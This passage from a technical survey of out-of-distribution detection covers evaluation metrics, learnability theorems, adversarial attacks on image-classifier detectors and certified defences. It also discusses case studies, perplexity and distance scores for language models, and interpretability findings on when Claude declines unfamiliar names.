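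| FPR95 of 0% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Rejects half the null inputs and 1% of familiar ones | 50 | 99 | 34% |

Most rejected inputs in every row are familiar. Even a detector that catches every null input at the usual threshold raises the share of rejected inputs that are null only from 14 to 17 percent, because the threshold still rejects 495 familiar inputs. A designer who wants fewer false alarms has to set the threshold to accept more familiar inputs, and FPR95 does not measure how many null inputs would then get through.

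Whether the false alarms matter depends on what happens to a rejected input. In the first row, a person checking the rejected inputs would look at about seven for each null input found. That rate of false alarms may be acceptable for a mail sorter but unworkable for a car that brakes at every rejection. The benefit is that null inputs fall from 1 percent of all inputs to 0.2 percent of accepted inputs.

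OpenOOD's "FPR@95" treats null inputs as the positives, so it measures the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95 percent of null ones. If that share were 20 percent, a detector given 9,900 familiar inputs and 100 null ones would reject 1,980 familiar inputs along with 95 null ones, so fewer than 5 percent of the rejected inputs would be null.

### What can be learned without null examples

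Even with better test sets, familiar data alone may not determine what to reject. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a detector can learn from familiar examples only. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible for its family of rules as the training set grows. The same algorithm must succeed for every pair of familiar and null distributions under consideration and for every value of α.

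For a rule h, let R_in(h) be its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its error rate on null ones. The overall error is (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h). Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every α,

min_h [(1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)] = (1 − α)·min_h R_in(h) + α·min_h R_out(h)

In words, a single rule has to be nearly the best on familiar inputs and nearly the best on null inputs at once. (Strictly, each minimum is a lower limit that the rules may only approach.)

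This condition can fail when the two distributions overlap. Suppose a digit reader's familiar inputs are half ones and half zeros, its null inputs are half Xs and half letter Os identical to the zeros, and only wrong decisions to accept or reject count as errors. The right side of the condition is zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and rejecting everything makes none on null inputs. On the left side, a single rule must handle both kinds of input. Accepting round marks gives an error rate of α/2, and rejecting them gives (1 − α)/2. At α = 0.5, the lowest possible error on the left side is therefore 25 percent.

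The proof starts from the fact that the training set, however many digits it has, contains no null inputs. It therefore gives no information about α, and the algorithm has to choose the same rule whatever α is. The error of a fixed rule, plotted against α, is a straight line. In the example, the lowest possible error rises along one line until α = 0.5 and falls along another after it, so no single rule can achieve it at every α. A detector that accepts round marks is the best choice when 1 input in 100 is null, but when 90 in 100 are null its error is 45 percent and the lowest possible is 5 percent.

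Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also prove impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on α. They conclude that designers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

Detection can be unlearnable even if null inputs never coincide with familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over this interval and all null inputs fall exactly on the missing point. One missing point does not change the odds of any familiar sample, so the training data give no hint of where it is. If a detector accepts a share a of the interval, and the missing point is equally likely to be anywhere, its average error is

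(1 − α)(1 − a) + α·a

When α is below one half, this is lowest at a = 1. The detector can do no better than accept everything.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that, if the distributions may overlap, any given detector fails on some choice of null inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri proved a related "no free lunch" theorem that also covers distributions that don't overlap. Under this theorem, no fixed number of training examples is enough for all cases if some arbitrarily large sets of points can be divided into familiar and null points in every possible way, and if the probabilities of those points can vary freely.

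These theorems concern the worst case, and a modest assumption reverses some of them. If every null input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones, a detector can accept exactly the inputs within τ of some training example and reject the rest for lack of nearby data. It provably never accepts a null input and rejects a share of familiar inputs that falls towards zero as training examples accumulate. Fang and colleagues had already shown that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds under this assumption if the space of possible inputs is bounded.

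The number of examples needed can still be impractically large. Suppose familiar inputs can fall anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1, and τ = 0.5. Dividing the cube into cells no more than 0.5 across, with an example in each, is enough to accept every familiar input. This takes 9 examples with two features and about 280 million with ten. Real data usually occupy much less of the space, which is one reason to measure distance between learned features. But the guarantee then requires null inputs to be at least τ away in feature space, and feature collapse can bring them closer.

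### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors would be misguided even with clean test sets. An uncertainty score measures a network's uncertainty about which known class to assign, and a feature-distance score measures how unusual the network's internal representation of the input is. Neither measures the probability that the input came from another distribution.

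Their simplest experiment produced a clear case of feature collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 percent accuracy, and used dogs as null inputs. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. Dogs and cats are not hard to tell apart, so the failure came from the features the network had learned.

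To estimate how much of this error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and null images. They treat its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as the minimum error for any detector that uses those features. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, the shortfall on a near-OOD set for ImageNet was more than 5 percentage points. This minimum is approximate, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

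Most detectors did worse than this floor because a designer without null examples cannot know which directions in feature space to keep. For each null set, Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for detecting it, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that suited one null set made others harder to detect.

Adding null examples to the training data solves the problem only for inputs like those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a null class. It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their null sets, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

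Some of their evidence has the same faults as the benchmarks. They count the "striped" class of the Textures set as null and report that uncertainty scores are close to chance on it. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pictures in this class often show zebras, which ImageNet includes, so a network may be right to accept some of them. In another test, the scores did little to separate null images from familiar photographs of several known objects, with an AUROC of about 0.6. This shows that uncertainty is not the same as novelty, but a user who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels may not mind if the system declines an ambiguous photograph.

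Detectors often work anyway, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and null inputs. Li and colleagues' cats and dogs example shows that a trained network can close such a gap, so this explanation has to be checked for each network and each kind of null input.

The question that Li and colleagues want detectors to answer also poses a difficulty, because any answer, like Bishop's density rule, needs an assumption about how null inputs are distributed. In their own example, familiar inputs are Gaussian around 0 and null inputs are Gaussian around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact density of familiar inputs has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, reaches 0.921, the best possible, because it ranks every input by how far left it lies.

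Li and colleagues conclude that a better density model can be a worse detector, but the wrong model scores higher only because the null inputs happen to be on the right. If they were centred at −2, its AUROC would drop to 0.079, while the exact density would still give 0.855. An engineer who knows that a failing sensor always reads high should use the one-sided rule. Without that knowledge, treating both sides alike gives up 0.066 of AUROC but avoids a detector that could be almost always wrong.

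## Whether rejection holds when inputs are chosen to defeat it

An attacker who can study a detector can choose inputs that break its assumptions about null inputs. The attacker may slightly alter a familiar input so that the classifier mislabels it, for example by changing the pixels of a 3 until a digit classifier outputs 8. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Or the attacker may alter a null input, such as a photograph of a shoe, until the detector accepts it.

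### What distance can protect

Small changes to many pixels add up in a nearly linear network. If an attacker moves each of n pixels by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the weighted sum increases by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.25 and m = 0.05, the increase is 9.8. A shift that large may move the image's features far from those of any training example. If it does, a rule based on distance between features rejects the image.

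But the attacker doesn't have to overshoot. A different change of the same size may move the 3's features among those of the 8s, where the distance rule accepts the wrong label. The features of a shoe may end up there too.

Distances between images are harder to manipulate in pixel space than in feature space. Changing 784 pixels by at most 0.25 each moves an image by at most 0.25 × √784 = 7, so a null image that lies more than 7 outside the accepted region stays outside. In feature space, the margin needed also depends on how much the network can stretch distances. The 12 residual blocks with α = 0.5 described earlier can stretch them by at most a factor of 130, so the margin would have to be about 900. However, pixel distance does little to catch a misread digit, because the altered 3 is still within 7 of a genuine 3, and two genuine digits can be farther apart than that.

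### The claim of natural immunity

Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, meaning that the networks have low confidence when they are wrong. The evidence is the test on MNIST digits mentioned earlier, which changed every pixel's value by 0.25.

| Classifier | Error rate on altered digits | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
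| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network's confidence averaged 60.6 percent on unaltered digits and 1.2 percent on the altered digits it misread, so a threshold could separate many of the unaltered digits from the mistakes. Because confidence cannot be negative, at most 12 percent of the mistakes had a confidence of 10 percent or more. With a threshold of 10 percent, the network would have accepted and misread fewer than 7 percent of the altered digits. Nobody reported how many unaltered digits that threshold would reject.

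Calling the RBF network "immune" is still too strong, because the attack takes a single step to raise the loss and does not try to produce confident mistakes. The loss can rise just because the image moves away from the centres of its own class, even if every other response stays low. An attacker who wanted the network to accept the digit would instead raise the response of a wrong class over many small steps. Goodfellow and colleagues report no such attack on the RBF network.

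### Attacks on deep-RBF networks

Habib Zadeh and colleagues ran stronger attacks on their deep-RBF networks, which measure distance between learned features. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives results for an iterative attack, which takes many small gradient steps. Accuracy on unaltered digits is 98 percent with the loose threshold and 95 percent with the strict one. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

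| Network | Wrong classes reached per digit | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.03 | 0.050 |
| Ordinary, trained with added noise | 1.16 | 0.102 |
| Deep-RBF, loose threshold | 3.93 | 0.175 |
| Deep-RBF, strict threshold | 1.09 | 0.178 |
| Deep-RBF, trained with added noise, loose threshold | 0.76 | 0.213 |
| Deep-RBF, trained with added noise, strict threshold | 0.03 | 0.230 |

Without noise added during training, the attack reached almost four times as many wrong classes on the deep-RBF network with the loose threshold as on the ordinary network. However, it had to change the images much more, by an average of about 4.9 instead of 1.4. The study does not give success rates for a fixed size of change, so these figures alone don't show which network is safer. With the strict threshold, the attack still reached about as many wrong classes on the deep-RBF network as on the ordinary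 one. When noise was added during training, it reached fewer on the deep-RBF network, and combining the noise with the strict threshold almost stopped the attack.

However, the figure of 0.03 depends as much on the attack as on the network. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also used a slower optimisation method, L-BFGS, which often succeeded where the iterative attack had failed. Against the best deep-RBF network, its average change was 0.108 per pixel, less than half that of the iterative attack's few successes. Fooling images therefore existed much closer to the digits than those the iterative attack found. Fooling the ordinary network trained with noise took an average change of 0.075, so by this measure the deep-RBF network required changes only about 1.4 times as large.

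The attacks only partly accounted for the rejection rule. Steering a digit towards a chosen class reduces its distance to that class, which also makes acceptance more likely. But the study's untargeted attacks only lowered the score of the correct class. They often left the image in the reject region, which the study counted as a success for the defence. The study describes no attack designed around the rejection threshold.

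L-BFGS also worked on null inputs. It turned 200 noise images, whose pixels had a standard deviation of 0.1, into images that the networks accepted as digits. The average change per pixel was 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the network. The changes were visible, and some images showed a faint trace of the target digit.

### Attacks that avoid the reject region

Other researchers added local classifiers to networks to catch adversarial examples. Neural reject, by Melis and colleagues, puts a support vector machine with Gaussian responses on a network's last hidden layer. It compares each input with stored training examples and rejects the input if no class scores high enough. Deep neural rejection, by Sotgiu and colleagues, does this at several layers and combines the scores with another support vector machine of the same kind.

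*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaced the stored examples with far fewer learned RBF centres to save computing time. For neural reject, 10 centres were enough to replace 736 stored examples on MNIST, and 100 were enough to replace more than 5,000 on CIFAR-10.

They also designed an attack that takes rejection into account. If s_j is the score for class j and y is the correct class, the attacker looks for the altered image x′, within a set distance of the original, that minimises

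s_y(x′) − max_j s_j(x′)

where j ranges over the wrong classes but not the reject option. Ending up in the reject region therefore gains the attacker nothing.

Even this attack can fail for a reason unrelated to the strength of the defence, as the two classes on a line show. Suppose each class has one unit with response exp(−2d²), where d is the distance from its centre. An attacker starts at x = −1.2, in the left-hand class, and can move by up to 1.5. The left-hand response changes quickly there, while the right-hand response is almost flat. The attacker therefore follows the slope of its objective left, towards x = −2.7, where both responses are below 0.004 and the system rejects the input. If the attacker had moved right, to x = 0.3, the responses would have been 0.38 for the right-hand class and 0.03 for the left-hand one, and a system with a threshold of 0.3 would have accepted the wrong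 label.

The attacker can find the correct direction by computing the slope on a copy of the detector with wider units. With responses of exp(−0.1d²), the slope at x = −1.2 points to the right. Crecchi and colleagues did this against deep neural rejection because their attack kept getting stuck in the reject region.

With thresholds that rejected 10 percent of unaltered images, all their detectors lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the unprotected network. Accuracy counts an altered image as correct if the detector rejects it. Very small changes raised accuracy because they pushed images into regions without training data, where the detectors rejected them. Larger changes moved images into regions occupied by other classes, so the detectors accepted them.

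Researchers disagree about whether a rejected image should count as a success. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that rejecting slightly altered familiar images raises needless alarms. An attacker can also disrupt a system that stops or calls a person at every rejection, even without causing any wrong labels.

Many detectors do worse than these when the attacker knows how they work. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection methods and bypassed them all. Some failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

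### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the option to decline altered images lets classifiers withstand changes at most twice as large as they could if they had to classify every image correctly. The proof assumes unlimited computing time.

Suppose a detector labels a familiar input x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance ε of x. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every input within ε/2 of x:

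1. Run the detector on the altered input x̂. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that it accepts, and output the label of that input.

The search must succeed because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. Error-correcting codes have the same property. For example, sending each bit three times lets a receiver detect two flipped copies but correct only one.

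Conversely, a classifier that is robust to changes of ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust to changes of ε. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier's label changes somewhere within ε/2 of it.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. The 2018 paper that introduced the Mahalanobis score reported results on adversarial examples that imply at least 81 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 20/255 per colour value. By the theorem, those results also imply a classifier with 81 percent accuracy under changes of 10/255, when the best known classifier reached 59 percent. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account.

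The argument's weak point is that the search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network, so a practical detector might exist without any practical classifier of matching robustness. Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to be limited by training data rather than computing time, and the construction needs no extra data. Results for certified methods, whose robustness is proved, closely match the theorem. One detector had 37 percent certified accuracy for changes of 8/255, and one classifier had 39 percent for changes half that size, 4/255.

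The theorem applies only to familiar inputs that have been altered. A null input has no correct label to recover, so even a classifier that isn't robust can reject everything in a neighbourhood around it, provided the neighbourhood contains no familiar inputs.

### Recent detectors under attack

Research in 2025 and 2026 also found that how well rejection holds depends on what the attacker knows. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) alters CIFAR-10 images so heavily that models standing in for human viewers often fail to recognise them, while the classifier keeps its original label. In effect, the attack makes null inputs that the classifier still accepts. The table shows how many inputs two detectors flagged.

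| Inputs | Mahalanobis score | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 70% | 53% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 98% | 0% |
| New attack, ignoring the detector | 100% | about 0% |

When an attacker included the Mahalanobis score in the attack's objective, the score's detection rate fell from 100 percent to 0, and every attack still succeeded. A nearest-neighbour detector that compares the directions of feature vectors never flagged the standard version of the attack, even though that version was not designed to evade it. Another detector seemed robust only because its threshold was set using the training images, and it wrongly flagged 77 percent of new images of familiar kinds.

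Training a classifier to resist adversarial examples does not ensure that it will reject null inputs chosen to fool it. *HALO* (2025) demonstrates this on a toy problem with two familiar regions and two null regions, where a perfectly robust detector exists. Its results suggest that training has to include attacks on both familiar and null examples.

An attacker may want to raise the familiarity score of a null image or lower that of a familiar one. A defence can also protect against only one of these attacks. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, find this weakness in ODIN, which shifts pixels to raise confidence, and in a method called PRO, which shifts them to lower it.

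Their own method, ROSS, adds random noise to many copies of the input and scores each copy. It uses the median score S_med and the median deviation from it, σ:

S = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ)

S₉₅ is the median score that 95 percent of familiar validation images exceed, and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Suppose S₉₅ = 0.6, λ = 0.05 and two images have a median score of 0.9. If σ is 0.05 for one and 0.25 for the other, their final scores are 1.2 and 0.96. The bonus is based on the idea that scores fluctuate more around null images.

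Stoica and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 0.40 over earlier methods under attack, although adding more noise lowers performance on unaltered images. They argue that ROSS resists gradient attacks because it uses no gradients itself. This argument is weak because an attacker can average gradients over many noisy copies of an image, and Tramèr warns that defences based on randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate.

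### Certified detection

A certified detector comes with a proof that no attack within some neighbourhood of an input can succeed, which replaces the search for attacks. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) bounds the classifier's confidence on every image that differs from a null image by at most ε in each pixel.

They use interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Suppose two pixels have the value 0.5 and can each change by 0.1, and a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂. Its output is at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. The next layer starts from these limits. The bounds are valid but can be loose, because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If two units copy x₁, their difference is always zero, but the method can only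 bound it between −0.2 and 0.2.

Training lowers the upper bound on confidence around a large collection of null images. The table compares the resulting networks with networks trained by outlier exposure, which lowers confidence only at the null images themselves. The attacked AUROC uses the highest confidence that an attack reached by altering each null image, and the guaranteed AUROC uses the proven upper bound on that confidence.

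| Familiar and null inputs | ε | Outlier exposure, unaltered | Outlier exposure, attacked | Certified, unaltered | Certified, attacked | Certified, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and grey photographs | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Digits and letters | 0.3 | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| House numbers and CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
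| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The guarantees are excellent when the null images look very different from the familiar ones, even though the null images used in training came from another collection. For letters there is almost no guarantee, because changing every pixel by 0.3 can make many letters resemble digits. On CIFAR-10, certification also worsened detection of unaltered images. Applying the bound only to the easiest 80 percent of null training images raised the AUROC on unaltered images to 0.856 but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 0.423.

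The earlier guarantee from Meinke and Hein, based on Gaussian mixtures over pixels, gave no useful bound in these tests. It covers regions around noise but not around letters, and an attack reduced their classifier's AUROC on letters from 0.929 to 0.031.

Interval bounds become loose in deep networks, so Bitterwolf and colleagues had to use fairly shallow ones, which classified about 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this limit by certifying a small separate network, the discriminator. It estimates the probability g(x) that an input is familiar. The combined probability of class k is

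P(k | x) = s_k(x)·g(x) + (1 − g(x))/K

where s_k is the softmax output of any classifier with K classes. Since s_k is at most 1, no class can have a probability above 1/K + g(x)·(K − 1)/K. With ten classes, if g is provably at most 0.2 throughout a neighbourhood, confidence there cannot exceed 0.28, even if the attacker completely controls the classifier's output.

The discriminator is a ReLU network whose last layer has only negative weights. The features entering that layer cannot be negative, so if any of them keep growing as the input moves away from the data, g falls towards zero and every class probability approaches 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found that this condition held in every case they checked. The combined classifier therefore becomes uncertain far from the data, as RBF networks do, but without local units.

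On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 94.99 percent, against 95.01 percent for an ordinary network. With house numbers as null inputs and ε = 0.01, its AUROC was 0.983 on unaltered images and 0.541 under attack, with a proven minimum of 0.533 for any attack within that ε. In the same comparison, outlier exposure fell from 0.973 to 0.000 under attack, and ACET, which trains on noise altered to make the network as confident as possible, fell from 0.993 to 0.046.

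These guarantees apply to very small changes of at most 0.01, which is less than 3 of the 255 brightness levels. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argues that, at the more common limit of 8/255, certified methods cannot compete with networks trained on attacks. But testing with a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is, and Meinke and colleagues found two such networks much less robust than earlier tests had suggested.

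Certified detection also needs a suitable collection of null examples, and it does not stop an attacker from making the classifier misread a familiar image. A guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 also provides little assurance at a working threshold. When Meinke and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images, neither their method nor any other they tested gave a useful limit on the share of altered null images that would be accepted.

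## Rejection in systems in use and in language models

Valdenegro-Toro points out that most machine learning models in practical use cannot answer "I don't know". Designers who add rejection also have to plan how to handle the rejected inputs. An expert can review a rejected microscope image later, but a moving car has to respond at once. Two studies measured rejection on these two kinds of task, though neither followed a system in routine operation.

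### Screening a fungus

In *How to define a rejection class based on model learning?*, Laroui, Descombes and colleagues (2020) studied microscope images of *Botrytis cinerea*, a fungus that attacks plants. Some antifungal molecules change its shape in characteristic ways, which helps biologists work out how the molecules act. A new molecule may cause a change that nobody has seen before, and a classifier should reject such images. The team had 1,196 images of four known shapes and 638 that an expert had assigned to none of them.

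Their method applies a density rule to the four class probabilities from an ordinary network. For each class, it fits a mixture of Gaussians to the network's probabilities for that class's training images. It then learns a cut-off that separates those images from images of the other known classes, and rejects any image that falls below all four cut-offs. The team used the unknown images only for testing.

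| Method | Known images classified correctly | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 91% | none |
| Threshold on the highest probability | 65% | 81% |
| Threshold on its lead over the second highest | 70% | 75% |
| Both thresholds, set by the costs of errors and rejections | 65% | 100% |
| Gaussian mixtures | 93% | 92% |

To choose the two single thresholds without using unknown images, Laroui and colleagues trained on three classes at a time and treated the fourth as unknown. The best threshold on the highest probability ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 depending on which class they left out, so no single value suited every kind of new shape.

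The Gaussian method misread or rejected only 7 percent of the known images, but this result depended on how the team fitted the curves. Probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, where a Gaussian curve fits them poorly, so the team first mirrored the values across those limits, counting 0.9 also as 1.1. Without this step, the method rejected only 28 percent of the unknown images. The 92 percent figure is also probably optimistic, because it comes from whichever of 16 variants did best on the test images.

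Rejected images are candidates for a new class, which an expert has to define before anyone can retrain the network to recognise it. A false rejection wastes some of the expert's time. If new shapes are rare, most of the rejected images will be familiar ones.

### A model car that stops itself

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of inputs that may be unlike a driving system's training data, such as a kangaroo, a vehicle with a trailer or a large bull bar, and ordinary objects in unusual light or weather. Of these, only the kangaroo is a new class. No expert can examine any of them while the car is moving, so the system has to respond automatically.

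Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested such a response on a car a tenth of normal size. They started with DAVE-II, a network that steers from camera images, and divided the steering angle into ten classes so that each could have an RBF unit. As in the networks of Habib Zadeh and colleagues, each unit computes a distance d_j. The probability of the null class is

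p_null = 1 / Π_j (1 + exp(λ − d_j))

where Π_j means the product over all classes. One distance well below λ is enough to make p_null small, while p_null approaches 1 only if every distance is well above λ. With λ = 4 and all the other distances very large, a smallest distance of 1 gives a p_null of 0.05 and a smallest distance of 9 gives 0.99. The car stopped if p_null exceeded 0.6.

The researchers laid black lines across the track to make the network steer wrongly, then drove the car towards them 12 times with each network. With the ordinary network, the car left its lane in eight runs and completed the other four. With the deep-RBF network, it left its lane in two runs, completed three and stopped in seven. Most of the benefit came from stopping, since the car still left its lane in two of the five runs in which it didn't stop.

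The deep-RBF network flagged 90.8 percent of the recorded images with black lines, and 96.4 percent of its alarms were correct. The second figure depends on what share of the images had black lines, so it does not give the share of ordinary frames that would stop the car. Stopping was safe because the car was moving at half a metre per second on a test track, but a needless stop on a motorway could cause an accident.

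Using a single network for steering and monitoring also saved time. On a desktop computer, it took 44 milliseconds per image, while the original steering network took 65 and a separate monitor based on a generative model took another 53.

In a second experiment, an attacker added a yellow note to some training images of traffic signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h signs. When 35 percent of the training data was altered this way, the note fooled an ordinary network about 90 percent of the time but hardly ever fooled the RBF version. Both networks failed once the altered share passed 70 percent.

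### Perplexity and distance for text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a softmax over its vocabulary, so it is a classifier whose classes are tokens. These classes don't describe the input, so an unfamiliar text can't fall outside them the way a picture of a shoe falls outside the ten digits. Researchers therefore need other signs that a text is unfamiliar.

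The closest equivalent of softmax confidence is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p(y_t | earlier tokens, x))

Here x is the input and y_t is the t-th of T output tokens. Lower perplexity means more confidence. If the model gives each output token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared perplexity with distance. They trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and then gave it other kinds of text. For CNN articles, it often produced "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this is easy to predict word by word, so it can have low perplexity even though it has nothing to do with the article.

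Their distance score uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the network. They average the embeddings over all the tokens of a summary, fit one Gaussian to the averages for the training summaries, and measure a new summary's Mahalanobis distance to it. A relative version subtracts the new summary's distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to the model's own summaries of general web pages. As with a likelihood ratio, the designer has to choose a background. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing other texts from BBC articles.

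| Null texts | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum conversations | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model's perplexity was usually lower on them than on BBC articles. Distance did much better on every set, especially on other news.

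Distance-based scores worked less well with a translation model. No score separated legal texts from the training data reliably, and the best AUROC, 0.511, was barely better than chance. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal texts also appeared in the training data. Although the texts came from another dataset, the model translated them well, so accepting them did no harm.

Ren and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well each score's ranking of the summaries agreed with the people's ranking. Tau is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones.

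| Score | BBC articles only | All sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.235 | 0.422 |

Among familiar articles, distance is nearly useless for finding poor summaries, while perplexity helps somewhat. When unfamiliar sources are included, distance works better than perplexity, and combining the two works better still. Ren and colleagues explain this by associating perplexity with ambiguity and distance with lack of data, which are also the two reasons for an image classifier to reject an input.

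A single Gaussian describes varied text crudely. *Rainproof* (2022) notes that a text classifier can have one Gaussian per class, but a text generator has no classes to fit them to, even though its training data form several clusters. The centre of a single Gaussian may then fall in an empty gap between clusters, as it does for the two classes on a line. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) finds that adapting a language model to one task can also damage its embeddings, because it distorts features that the task does not need but that are needed to detect unfamiliar text. This is similar to feature collapse.

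### Features that signal a known name

Researchers can also look for signs of familiarity in a model's internal activations. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those activations, such as whether the model can recall facts about a person. Another is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

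*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Changing these features could make the model decline questions about known names or invent facts about unknown ones. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before its training as a chat assistant, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have reused an existing signal.

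Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit, meaning a group of connected features, is active by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this circuit, and the model answers. The circuit stays active for "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model quite consistently replied that he plays chess.

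The same error can happen without intervention if the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several features for known names and answers were weakly active, which probably helped suppress the default refusal.

This resembles the effect of the constant in LeNet-5's loss, with which LeNet-5 chooses the null class unless the input is close enough to a known class. Claude likewise declines unless something in the question is familiar. Both systems reject by default and answer only when they have positive evidence.

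But an RBF unit's response fades with distance because of its formula, whereas Claude learned its known-entity features in training. These features may therefore activate for some unfamiliar names, and the experiments do not show that they measure distance from the training data. A response to the name also does not establish that the model has learned the particular fact the user wants. Anthropic adds that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

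### Unfamiliar inputs and unknown answers

Recognising the subject of a question is different from having an answer to it.

| Question | Familiar subject | Known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport did Michael Jordan play? | yes | yes |
| What did Julius Caesar eat on his tenth birthday? | yes | no |
| Which sport does a little-known local athlete play? | no | yes |
| Which sport does an invented athlete play? | no | no |

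Rejection by lack of data would accept the question about Caesar, because the training data contain a lot about him, and reject the question about the local athlete. Rejecting the second question is sensible if the model has to rely on memory, but wrong if the user has supplied an article that contains the answer.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, leave out necessary context, have an unclear meaning, or concern facts that have changed since training. Few of these problems involve an unfamiliar subject. For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram. The drug and calculation are familiar, but the question omits the dog's weight.

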